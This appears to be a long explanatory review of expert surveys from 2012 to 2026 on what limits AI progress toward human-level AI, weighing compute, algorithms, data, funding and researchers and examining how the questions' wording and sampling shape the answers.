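The shares add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five entries. The table therefore ranks the approaches by how many respondents thought each was worth including. More respondents ticked cognitive science than any other entry, but more than half left it out, and the table doesn't show how many of its supporters would have ranked it first. Adding the shares of related entries may count the same person more than once, so it doesn't show how many people ticked at least one of them. For example, between 32.5% and 56.2% of respondents ticked at least one of the two "other method" entries, depending on how much their supporters overlapped.

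Some entries did surprisingly badly compared with closely related ones. Embodied systems got more than eight times as many ticks as robotics, although robots are the most obvious example of embodied systems. Probability theory had been the most popular single method at AGI-09, but Bayesian nets, which apply it, came last here. Respondents may have been drawing a fine distinction, or they may have preferred labels that sounded like research programmes over ones that sounded like tools.

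The entry "No method will ever contribute to this aim" is odder still, because about 30 people ticked it, but only two answered "never" when the next question asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 10% chance of existing. Perhaps most of the 30 meant that no single method would be enough, which would put them closer to the AGI-09 majority than to the sceptics.

Müller and Bostrom asked the question to get respondents thinking about what HLMI would involve before forecasting its date, and to see whether supporters of particular approaches gave different dates. They didn't intend it to find the leading approach. They found no relevant correlations. They call the list an eclectic mix and say its particular options are "not of much significance".

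### How the four groups compared

The groups' choices differed significantly only on whole brain emulation. About 33 of its 49 or so ticks came from the AGI group and none from the most-cited authors. Without the AGI group, it would have had about 16 ticks from 98 people, or roughly 17%.

The absence of other significant differences is only weak evidence that the groups agreed. With 29 replies from the most-cited authors and 72 from the AGI group, support for cognitive science would have had to differ by about 22 percentage points to pass the usual test of significance. A 15-point gap could have gone undetected, even though it would have moved cognitive science from first place to sixth or seventh in one group's ranking if the other shares had stayed the same.

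People who refused to answer may have differed more. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, told the organisers he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 non-respondents by email and got three more replies. They compared these with the original responses on forecast dates but not on choice of approaches, so nobody knows whether people like Dreyfus would have ranked the approaches differently.

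The results of a conference poll may depend on which conference is polled. A 2018 survey of attendees at three AI events, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), found that the event people attended significantly affected all of their forecasts. Those at the Prague event, which included that year's AGI conference, expected AI to take over human tasks sooner and were more certain about it. The finding concerns dates, but people who disagree that much about timing may well disagree about what remains to be done.

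### Why cognitive science came first

The three most popular entries are all guided by the human mind or brain. Respondents' own fields explain only part of this. Of the 170 respondents, 107 named computer science as their home discipline, 20 named philosophy, 14 psychology or cognitive science, and 3 biology or neuroscience. Cognitive science got about 81 ticks, so even if everyone from those smaller disciplines ticked it, at least 44 came from people in other fields.

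The kind of computer scientist invited probably mattered more. The AGI group supplied the most responses, and its members belonged to a movement with a particular idea of intelligence. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, writes in *Artificial General Intelligence* that such research takes "a holistic or integrative viewpoint on intelligence" and aims for one system that can learn, reason, perceive and act. An integrated cognitive architecture is a design for such a system, and cognitive science is the natural place to look for the functions it needs. The Thessaloniki group was also more interested in theories of mind than in engineering.

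These two groups probably didn't produce the result by themselves, though, because the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors would then have ticked cognitive science much less often, and Müller and Bostrom found no significant difference. Sandberg and Bostrom had likewise found no link between respondents' fields and how brain-like they expected the first human-level machine to be, although their groups were even smaller. The preference may have been common across the field. In 2012 the human mind was the only working example of general intelligence, and many researchers reasoned that they couldn't build another without a theory of how the mind works.

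Allowing several answers also favoured broad labels. Supporters of neural networks, logic or embodied systems could tick cognitive science as well as their own approach, but few non-specialists had a reason to tick Bayesian nets or swarm intelligence. In a single-choice poll, some of those 81 people would have had to decide whether cognitive science was their main hope or just a useful source of ideas.

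### The ranking and the rise of deep learning

In the autumn of 2012, weeks before Müller and Bostrom sent their first invitations, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs using two graphics cards. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The result persuaded much of the field to turn to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. According to an OpenAI analysis cited by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the computation used to train landmark systems doubled every 3.5 months over the six years to 2018, which is more than a tenfold increase each year.

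AlexNet combined neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which came fourth, fifth and sixth on the list, each ticked by 35% to 40% of respondents. Respondents as a group had slightly less faith in these ingredients of deep learning than in approaches that started from the mind or brain. Cognitive science got only about 14 more ticks than neural networks. The published totals don't show how many people expected the combination to work. Anywhere from none to 35.5% of respondents could have ticked all three. The raw data, which Müller and Bostrom put online, would give the actual number.

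Supporters of cognitive science can claim some credit for what followed. Neural networks began as a simplified model of nerve cells, psychologists helped to revive them in the 1980s, and reinforcement learning drew heavily on research into how animals learn. But the Transformer came out of work on machine translation, not a theory of human thought. The question was about HLMI rather than the next decade's products, so success at recognising images or writing text doesn't settle which approach will have contributed most by the time machines can do most professions.

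The AGI-09 respondents' low expectations of what funding would achieve look worse in hindsight, because developers later spent vastly more on training and got much more capable systems. But in 2009 the field had neither AlexNet nor the Transformer, and much of a $100 billion annual budget might have gone to larger versions of methods that didn't scale well. The respondents could have underestimated what money would eventually achieve and still been right that the field first needed better ideas.

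Even a correct forecast of which approach would contribute most wouldn't identify the biggest obstacle. Two researchers could both have ticked neural networks in 2012, one thinking the networks only needed faster chips and the other thinking they only needed a better learning algorithm. An approach can also contribute a great deal and then no longer be in short supply. If slow hardware was the main problem in 2012, the people who ticked faster hardware were right, but their answer doesn't identify what was still missing once chips had improved.

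The entry that comes closest to naming an obstacle is "Other method(s) currently completely unknown". About a third of respondents ticked it, which meant they thought an idea nobody yet had might be among the most important contributions. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a collection of remarks from the poll, one respondent says that a barrier can also "arise from an unexpected direction". The respondent's example is David Hilbert's plan to mechanise mathematics, which looked much more plausible in 1900 than in 1935. In between, Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The respondent didn't think the theorem itself prevented AI. People who ticked the entry could later point to the Transformer as the kind of idea they had been waiting for, but their answers don't show whether they thought one such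 idea would be enough.

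## The AI Impacts surveys and the question of halved inputs

Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would help to build human-level AI. AI Impacts instead asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade if each of five inputs had been in smaller supply: hardware, algorithms, data, funding and researcher effort. Respondents gave a percentage for each, so their answers come closer to measuring what holds the field back than a list of ticked approaches does. But the answers concern past progress in AI generally, so anyone using them to identify the main obstacle to AGI has to infer from the past to the future and from AI in general to AGI.

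### Who answered

AI Impacts and its collaborators included the question in all three of their published surveys.

| Survey | Who was invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six leading venues in 2022 | 2,778 | 15% |

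The 2022 survey covered only half the authors because another research team was surveying the rest. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), about 4,271 people received invitations. The 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal, which could have made its results hard to compare with earlier ones. Grace and colleagues checked and found that the dates for HLMI given by authors from the new venues and authors from the original two conferences differed by only about three months.

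AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two pilot groups of 1,003 people each, one offered $50 and the other nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. The team also sent an advance notice and at least four reminders. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, compared with 73% in 2022. The 2022 figure is a little worrying because the inputs question came about halfway through, and some people may have left before reaching it.

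To check for self-selection, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who hadn't replied. Researchers at companies were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. They found little sign that self-selection distorted forecasts of when HLMI would arrive or how it would turn out, but they didn't report the same check for the inputs question. Company researchers may well have different views on inputs, since many of them work where the largest training runs take place and know what those runs cost.

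### The question and the results

In its published questionnaire, AI Impacts acknowledges that "progress in AI capabilities" is an imprecise idea and tells respondents to understand it as they naturally would. It then describes a past decade with less of one input and asks, "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?" The table shows the key words of each version and the median answers AI Impacts reported for 2016 and 2022.

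| Input | What respondents had to imagine | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The cost of computing "had fallen by only a factor of 5", instead of 20 | 50% | 60% |
| Algorithms | "half as much progress in AI algorithms" | 50% | 50% |
| Data | "half as much effort put into increasing the size and availability of training datasets" | 40% | 50% |
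| Funding | "half as much funding (in both academic and industry labs)" | 40% | 35% |
| Researcher effort | "only half as much researcher effort had gone into AI research" | 30% | 25% |

Hardware tied with algorithms for first in 2016 and ranked first alone in 2022. It ranked first again in 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, who chart that year's results without giving the medians. They conclude that respondents thought all five inputs had contributed substantially.

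Between 2016 and 2022, hardware and data each gained 10 points, while funding and researcher effort each lost 5, which suggests a shift towards the physical ingredients of large models. This may be because the 2022 respondents were looking back on the decade that began with AlexNet, while the decade the 2016 respondents were considering was half over when AlexNet appeared. But the 2016 medians come from only 59 to 71 people per input, since each person who reached the question saw a random three of the five versions. People also tend to give round numbers, so a few different answers could move a median by 5 or 10 points.

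Individual answers varied widely. In 2023 the researchers received many more answers of 0% or 100% than they expected, and they suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question. Taken literally, an answer of 100% for hardware meant that AI would have made no progress in a decade if computing costs had fallen fivefold.

### A larger cut for hardware

Hardware's first place looks less secure because respondents imagined a larger cut to hardware than to researchers or funding. If computing costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20, a fixed budget buys only a quarter as much computation, whereas researchers and funding were each cut by half.

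A rough correction is to assume that each halving of computation leaves the same fraction of progress. In 2022 the median respondent thought that cutting computation to a quarter, which is two halvings, would leave 40% of the progress. One halving would then leave √0.40, or about 63%, for a loss of 37%. That puts hardware well behind algorithms and data, and only just ahead of funding. The same correction reduces the 2016 loss from 50% to 29%, which moves hardware from joint first to last.

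AI Impacts chose its wording because hardware improves by multiplication, and on a logarithmic scale a fivefold improvement is about half of a twentyfold one. Respondents may have thought about algorithms in the same way. If algorithms had become 400 times more efficient over the decade, half as much progress on a logarithmic scale would have made them 20 times more efficient, a larger cut than hardware's. In that case, hardware's lead over algorithms would be justified, and the questions about researchers and funding would have asked about milder cuts. The wording doesn't show which scale respondents had in mind, so the ranking of hardware against algorithms remains uncertain.

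The sample answers may also have raised the estimates for hardware. The questionnaire gave 75% and 20% as example answers for hardware, 50% and 20% for researcher effort, and only 20% for the other three inputs. People who are unsure of a number often shift their guess towards one they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The 2016 and 2022 questionnaires used the same examples, so their results can't show how much the examples affected the answers.

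Researchers invent the algorithms, yet the median respondent in 2022 thought that halving algorithmic progress would have reduced AI progress twice as much as halving researcher effort. Respondents apparently thought that half as many researchers would have found well over half of the important ideas, perhaps because many teams were working on the same problems. So someone can think AGI needs new algorithms without thinking that hiring more researchers is the best way to get them.

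### When there is only one obstacle

Whether one obstacle exists at all depends on how the inputs combine. A simple formula, of a kind economists often use for production, multiplies them:

progress = compute^0.5 × algorithms^0.3 × data^0.2

The exponents, which are invented for the example, show how strongly progress responds to each input. Halving compute multiplies progress by 0.5^0.5, or about 0.71, a 29% reduction. Halving algorithms reduces progress by 19%, and halving data reduces it by 13%. Compute matters most here, but it isn't *the* obstacle, because more of any input would help. Doubling compute would raise progress by 41%, doubling algorithms by 23% and doubling data by 15%. A laboratory that could double its data cheaply might sensibly do that first.

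At the other extreme, the inputs work like parts of a car. Extra engines are useless to a factory that has run out of wheels, and output depends on whichever part is scarcest:

progress = the smallest of compute, algorithms and data

Suppose there is enough compute for 4 units of progress, but algorithms are sufficient for only 2 and data for 6. Progress is then 2 units. Halving algorithms reduces it to 1. Halving compute still leaves enough for 2 units, and halving data leaves enough for 3, so in either case progress stays at 2. Algorithms are the binding constraint, meaning the input that limits progress.

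| Input | Loss if halved, inputs multiply | Loss if halved, scarcest input decides |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 29% | 0% |
| Algorithms | 19% | 50% |
| Data | 13% | 0% |

A researcher can correctly name a single obstacle only in the second case. If most researchers had agreed that the field was in that case, one survey median would have been large and several close to zero. The actual medians in 2022 were 60% for hardware, 50% for algorithms and 50% for data.

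Those medians don't fit the multiplying formula well either, because the formula's three losses add up to only 61% and the survey's add up to 160%. They look more like a third case, in which the scarcest input limits progress and all three are equally scarce. If compute, algorithms and data were each enough for exactly 2 units of progress, halving any one of them would halve progress. A respondent who thought this way would find it hard to answer a poll that allowed only one obstacle.

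The high totals may have more mundane explanations. The five inputs overlap, since funding pays for both chips and researchers, so respondents may have counted the same loss more than once. Medians can also hide disagreement. If some respondents thought hardware was the binding constraint and others thought algorithms were, the medians could make it look as though respondents generally saw several moderate obstacles. The individual answers, which AI Impacts has released in anonymised form, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

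### How far one input can replace another

Real inputs probably fall between the two extremes. Economists describe the range with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. It is 0 when the scarcest input decides everything, 1 when the inputs multiply as in the first formula, and higher when they replace each other more easily. For research labour L and compute K, with equal weights, a standard formula is

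research output = (½L^r + ½K^r)^(1/r)

where the elasticity is 1/(1 − r). If L and K both start at 1, so does output. The table shows what happens when a laboratory gets ten times as much research labour and no extra compute.

| Elasticity | Research output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |

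If the elasticity is below 1, adding labour raises output only up to a limit, and compute becomes the obstacle. If it is above 1, enough good researchers, or AI systems that do the same work, can make up for a shortage of chips.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in 2025 from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the simpler version, labour and compute could easily replace each other. The other version accounted for the growing size of leading models, which makes a full-scale experiment more expensive each year. In that version, labour and compute were complements, meaning that each was of limited use without the other. Data from four companies over a decade are too limited to show which version is right.

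The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a method that works in a small model also works in a large one, a clever team can make progress with few chips. If the most important methods show their value only at full scale, the team has to wait for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest algorithmic gains grew with the size of the training run, which points towards the second view. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. This is the scarcest-input rule applied to algorithms and compute.

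Researchers who disagree about how well one input can substitute for another could give different answers to a poll on obstacles even if they agreed on how many chips, people and datasets the field had. None of the AI Impacts questions covered substitution directly. A survey could do so with a question about changing two inputs together, such as doubling researcher effort while halving compute.

### Unlimited compute

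Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI events in 2018 and asked about the effect of unlimited computing resources, whereas AI Impacts asked about the effect of having less hardware. Their question has an advantage for identifying obstacles, because removing a shortage shows what it was holding back.

In the example where the scarcest input determines progress, unlimited compute would change nothing, because algorithms would still hold progress at 2. Unlimited algorithmic progress would double it to 4, where compute would limit it. Answers to the question can therefore show both the present obstacle and the next one.

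A researcher who expects unlimited compute to make little difference is saying that something else is the obstacle. Expecting a large difference is less informative, because if progress is the product of several inputs, an unlimited supply of any one of them produces unlimited progress. Respondents might have expected just as much from unlimited data or algorithms if the survey had asked about them.

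Unlimited compute is also harder to imagine than a smaller budget, because it would let researchers use methods that are hopeless today, such as trying every possible program up to a certain length. Someone could believe that this would produce AGI and still think that better algorithms are the only realistic way to get there. A question about ten times as much compute would avoid this problem and be closer to a choice a laboratory or government could face.

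### Why the largest past contributor may not be the next obstacle

Even perfect answers about the past decade wouldn't settle what the field needs next. Suppose that ten years ago compute was sufficient for 1 unit of progress, algorithms for 2 and data for 6, and that the scarcest input limited progress. Compute then grew until it was sufficient for 4 units, while the others stayed the same. Progress doubled from 1 to 2, entirely because of compute. But once compute passed 2, algorithms became the limit, and more compute added no further progress.

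In this case, an accurate respondent to the AI Impacts question would have to answer that slower growth in compute would not have reduced progress, although compute was responsible for the whole improvement. On a logarithmic scale, half of compute's growth from 1 to 4 would have taken it to 2, which was just enough for the progress that occurred. The question measures how much progress a particular cut would have prevented, which can differ from how much the input contributed.

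The reverse can happen when inputs are multiplied together. An input that contributed most because its supply grew fastest may become the main obstacle once that growth stops. With the exponents used earlier, a hundredfold increase in compute raises progress tenfold, while a tenfold improvement in algorithms raises it only twofold. If electricity shortages then stopped compute from growing, its large past contribution would be a good reason to consider it the next obstacle. Researchers who agree that hardware mattered most in the past can therefore disagree about whether it will be the main obstacle in the future.

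Respondents in 2022 who gave hardware 60% might have been warning that the field would need much more of it, or describing a shortage that a decade of cheaper chips had largely solved. To distinguish between these interpretations, a survey would need questions about how scarce each input will be and how useful another unit of it would be.

The question also has no option for the view that known ideas only need more scale. People who hold that view would probably give high figures for both hardware and data, but so would people who think both were essential to past progress and that present methods have nearly reached their limit.

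### All tasks and all occupations

In the 2023 survey, as in the two earlier ones, forecasts for all tasks (HLMI) differed from those for all occupations (full automation of labour).

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Each time, the date for occupations was more than 60 years later than the date for tasks. The gap was much smaller for a 10% chance, which the 2023 forecasts put at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

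In 2016, the difference between forecasts for HLMI and full automation was largest among people who estimated probabilities for fixed dates. Their median chance of arrival within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. The answer format also mattered. In 2023, people who gave the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

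Grace and colleagues suggest differences in what respondents read beforehand as a possible cause. Only the question on tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on occupations, respondents estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. In 2023 the most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and healthcare. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well be more cautious about all jobs than someone who has only read the words "every task".

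A similar effect could change which obstacle researchers name. A person thinking about surgeons might see clumsy robots or a lack of medical data as the main problem, while a person thinking about AI researchers might worry about original ideas. Timing matters too, because a researcher who expects human-level AI in 20 years has more reason to trust present methods than one who expects it in 90. The inputs question doesn't mention AGI, so it avoids disputes over the definition. But AI Impacts used essentially one wording for each input, so its surveys can't show whether different wording would change the ranking.

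A third forecasting method gave dates much closer to those for tasks. Respondents estimated how far their own area of research had come towards human-level ability since they entered it, and the survey team projected that rate forward. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was that an area would reach human level in 19 years. This suggests that the question on occupations produced the unusual result, although progress in separate areas would not necessarily produce a machine that can do everything.

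### The dispute over asking for predictions

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that the 2023 survey treated its respondents as having privileged knowledge of the future. In their view, asking experts for probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion normal in science, and leaves no room for people who would describe the issues differently. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Their own survey of AI researchers included an open question about what worried people most.

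AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025 after coverage of the London survey, defends asking for guesses. It argues that policymakers have to act on some view of the future anyway, and that the estimates of many informed people are often better than policymakers' own unstated assumptions. It accepts that the forecasts are rough, and says that AI Impacts tests questions on people who think aloud as they answer.

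Much of the FAQ is about sampling, where AI Impacts has the stronger case. AI Impacts contrasts its 15% response rate with 4% for the London survey, a figure based on the 4,260 responses analysed out of 99,516 invitations. The London team reports 7.6% because it counts everyone who started the questionnaire. This is probably the fairer comparison, since AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question. It is still about half the AI Impacts rate, and the London team offered no payment.

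A good sample doesn't resolve the objection about framing. The objection has less force against the inputs question than against forecasts of human extinction, since researchers had lived through the decade they were judging. But they had never seen that decade with half the data or slower progress in hardware. Each answer was also a single percentage with no range, so a respondent who was confident in 50% and one who had no idea could both write 50. The optional comment boxes, where respondents could explain their answers, would be the best place to look for obstacles that the five inputs leave out.

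AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and the FAQ described its results as "coming soon". AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026, so the 2023 survey is the latest in the series with published results on how researchers compare the five inputs.

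## The Georgetown survey of 2022 on what drives AI progress

The AI Impacts surveys asked which inputs had mattered over the past decade, but not which would matter next. In mid-2022, a team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked American AI researchers about both. Supporters of proposals for a National AI Research Resource wanted to spend $2.25 billion, largely because they thought researchers were short of compute. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), two of the survey's designers recall that they wanted to hear from researchers because policymakers had dominated this debate.

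### Who answered

Gelles and colleagues took most of the names for their sample from papers published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. They added LinkedIn users who were machine learning engineers or had technical jobs at 46 AI startups. They ran pilots in late spring 2022 and sent the main survey in June. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Of the people who finished, 67% worked in academia, 29% in industry and 3% in government.

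The list had about 31,000 names. If everyone on it got an invitation, fewer than 2% replied, compared with 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey, so self-selection could be substantial. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, an archive of the survey's materials, mentions another 47 responses that the team gathered through its networks and excluded from the analysis. Including them doesn't change the core results, but this is a weak check because those people also selected themselves.

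OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about five months after most respondents had answered. Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) published a report on the survey the following April. The conference paper came out in March 2024, when the answers were almost two years old and language models had already changed the field.

### Drivers of the past decade and the next

Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that AI progress over the past decade had resulted from each of five factors. They then did the same for the next decade.

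| Factor | Strongly agreed, past decade | Strongly agreed, next decade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% | −19 |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% | −3 |
| Stronger backing for AI projects | 33% | 42% | +9 |
| A larger number of researchers | 32% | 35% | +3 |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% | +22 |

Compute fell from first place to fourth, while algorithms rose from last to first. Only these two changes were statistically significant. In the ranking for the next decade, data, backing and compute were within four points of each other, so their order means little.

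The percentages for each decade add up to more than 200% because respondents rated every factor separately and could strongly agree with all five. *The AI innovation race*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, wrongly reports that respondents chose the most important factor and that 59% thought compute had been the primary driver of progress.

A single-choice question could have produced a different winner. Suppose 100 researchers gave the ratings for the next decade, and the 40 who strongly agreed about compute were all among the 53 who strongly agreed about algorithms. If those 40 thought compute mattered slightly more, compute would get 40 votes and algorithms 13. Compute would win as long as the other 47 spread their votes across the remaining factors. Algorithms could also win easily with the same ratings.

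The rating scale also explains one of the survey's main findings, that most respondents expected compute's role to stay the same or shrink. The 59% who strongly agreed about compute's past role had given it the highest possible rating, so their rating for its future role could only stay the same or fall. This ceiling may have exaggerated compute's decline, but it can't explain why algorithms overtook compute.

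As in the earlier polls, the ranking of drivers isn't a ranking of obstacles. Some respondents may have rated compute lower because they thought the field would need less of it, and others because they thought it would need more than it could afford. According to a 2020 analysis that Gelles and colleagues cite, growth in compute would become unrealistically expensive if it continued at the same pace. Respondents who found that convincing could have rated compute low as a future driver because they considered it the main obstacle.

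CSET's researchers suggested another reason, which Gilbert + Tobin quote, to be cautious about the respondents' forecast that algorithms would matter more. Researchers tend to find progress through "brute force" less interesting than progress that needs their own knowledge and creativity, so the forecast may partly reflect what they enjoy working on.

### What respondents' own projects lacked

The other questions were about respondents' own work. Gelles and colleagues asked them to think of their project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field. Asked what had made it succeed, 90% rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for "large amounts of compute" and 51% for "unique data". The wording favored talent, since almost any research project needs skill, but many good ones use modest amounts of compute and public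 data. A more even comparison would have asked about an unusually large or talented team.

If the budget of their current or latest project doubled, 52% of respondents said they would first hire people, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. The 52% combines two answers, one for hiring researchers and one for hiring programmers or engineers. At least one of these must have had 26% or more, so a hiring answer was the most common even before the team combined them.

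However, what people would buy depends partly on what they already get free. Among academics, 82% used computers on their own institution's premises, and 46% used nothing else. Many of these academics would have had little reason to spend their project's money on compute, even if the shared machines were slow or crowded.

Respondents also said how often in the past two years they had rejected, revised or abandoned a project for lack of compute, data or available researchers. They rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Lack of data was also the most common reason for revising a project, and the other two reasons did not differ significantly. Still, 76% had revised a project at least "sometimes" because they didn't have enough compute, while 43% had never rejected one for that reason. This may be because a team short of chips can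 often run a smaller experiment, whereas a team that can't get medical records may have nothing to study.

Compute did better when respondents picked the kinds of government help they would find useful. Grants got 325 votes, compute 268, data 238, technical staff 148, and guidelines and standards 124. Respondents who would rather hire staff than buy chips might still prefer free chips to technical staff chosen by someone else.

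Respondents' worry about compute depended more on how much they used than on whether they worked in academia or industry. Academics spent less on compute than industry researchers but reported similar numbers of GPU-hours, though some may have been using slower chips. They were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access, but they were not significantly more worried about compute over the next decade. Heavy users in both groups were more worried, and those in academia were the most worried. According to CSET, heavy users also chose compute more often as their top budget priority.

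Heavy users of compute were also more likely to say that it had driven the field's progress and would continue to do so. They may have known more about what large experiments can achieve, or they may have gone into compute-intensive work because they already believed compute mattered. Either way, the field-wide averages depend on how many heavy users answered.

### A project's limits and the field's limits

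The survey covered what limits researchers' own projects and what limits AI research as a whole, but not what stands between current systems and AGI. The answers on talent differed between projects and the field. Hiring was the most popular use of a bigger budget, but only 35% strongly agreed that more researchers would drive the field's progress over the next decade, the lowest figure for any factor. These answers are compatible because a laboratory with more money can hire a good researcher away from another laboratory, which helps its own project without adding anyone to the field. Respondents may also have wanted better colleagues, not just more of them.

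A survey can understate a shortage of compute because people adapt to it until they stop noticing it. Gelles and Kinoshita told AIhub that they had expected researchers to put compute above everything else. They concluded that academics with little compute had already moved into subfields and projects that didn't need much. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Researchers who do this will rarely have to drop a project for lack of compute, but the shortage still prevents some experiments from being proposed.

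Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) give an example of the harm those missing experiments can do in *$100K or 100 Days*. When OpenAI's image model CLIP did very well in 2021, people gave much of the credit to its contrastive loss, which rewards the model for matching images to the right captions. Controlled experiments showing that the loss deserved less credit took about three years to appear. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field would explore more alternatives if smaller groups could afford such experiments. If they're right, a shortage of compute can slow the search for better algorithms even when no researcher names it as an obstacle.

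The survey is even weaker evidence about AGI, because it asked about "AI progress", which includes better tumour detection and cheaper speech recognition. So the 53% who strongly agreed about algorithms were not saying that AGI needs new ones. Gelles and colleagues write that compute was holding back "progress towards more generalizable models", but only for a small minority of researchers.

Micah Musser (2023), lead author of the CSET report, argued in *The Hill* that AI policy should be suited to the whole field, "not just to a few important but anomalous language models". That is reasonable for a national research budget, which also has to serve roboticists and medical researchers. For anyone asking about AGI, though, those few models may matter more than the rest of the field. A researcher who thinks language models won't lead to AGI would disagree, but a survey of the whole field can't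 settle that dispute.

### Surveys since ChatGPT

No one appears to have repeated the Georgetown questions with a comparable group, but AI research has changed considerably since then. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted papers on foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks. These papers made up 2% of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022, when CSET ran its survey, and 35% in 2024.

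Most of that work didn't need a very large computing cluster. The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, and projects with more chips didn't reliably have more impact. Only 13% of the papers dealt with pre-training, the one stage that used significantly more GPUs than the others. But these figures, like the Georgetown answers about successful projects, leave out work that researchers never started because they couldn't afford it.

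Academics were not very happy with their compute when Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 of them directly about it in April 2024. Most were PhD students who had heard about the survey through colleagues or social media. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud compute. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at 3 out of 5 or lower, where 3 was neutral. The survey covered only compute, so it can't show whether respondents had a greater shortage of data or colleagues.

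In interviews, researchers from leading companies gave compute a bigger role. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees imagined that AI systems had replaced everyone at their company, with 30 digital copies of each person thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplied research labour by 900. They estimated that progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster, and most said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run on the available chips. Their answers are compatible with those of the Georgetown respondents who wanted to hire, because removing a shortage of talent could leave compute as the next constraint. But the sample can't represent the industry, because it was only five people, whom the interviewers found through their own contacts.

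For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could do AI research. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. In 15 interviews, researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Staff at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Gelles and colleagues had found little difference between academia and industry, but they asked about resources, and only some of their industry respondents could have worked at the leading companies.

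The 2026 surveys that rank what researchers lack cover narrower kinds of work. Prolific's *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development* asked AI practitioners for their biggest bottleneck in AI safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. Limits on human feedback came first with 30%, followed by evaluation with 24%, gaps in theory with 22%, and compute and other resources with 15%. Prolific sells access to people who provide human feedback, so it had an interest in that result. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), safety and ethics researchers ranked lack of time as the biggest barrier to running studies with human participants, followed by funding and then finding participants. One interviewee said computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper, so chips are probably not the main problem for every AI researcher.

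The gap between universities and companies has become much more visible since 2022. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none from academia. Training compute for notable models has kept growing fast, so developers have acted as though it is at least as important as before. The National AI Research Resource is now a pilot that has supported about 900 research teams and educators, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. Allen and Taufer suggest new surveys of what researchers at less wealthy institutions need, because little data about them is available.

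## Two votes on whether scaling current methods is enough, 2022 and 2025

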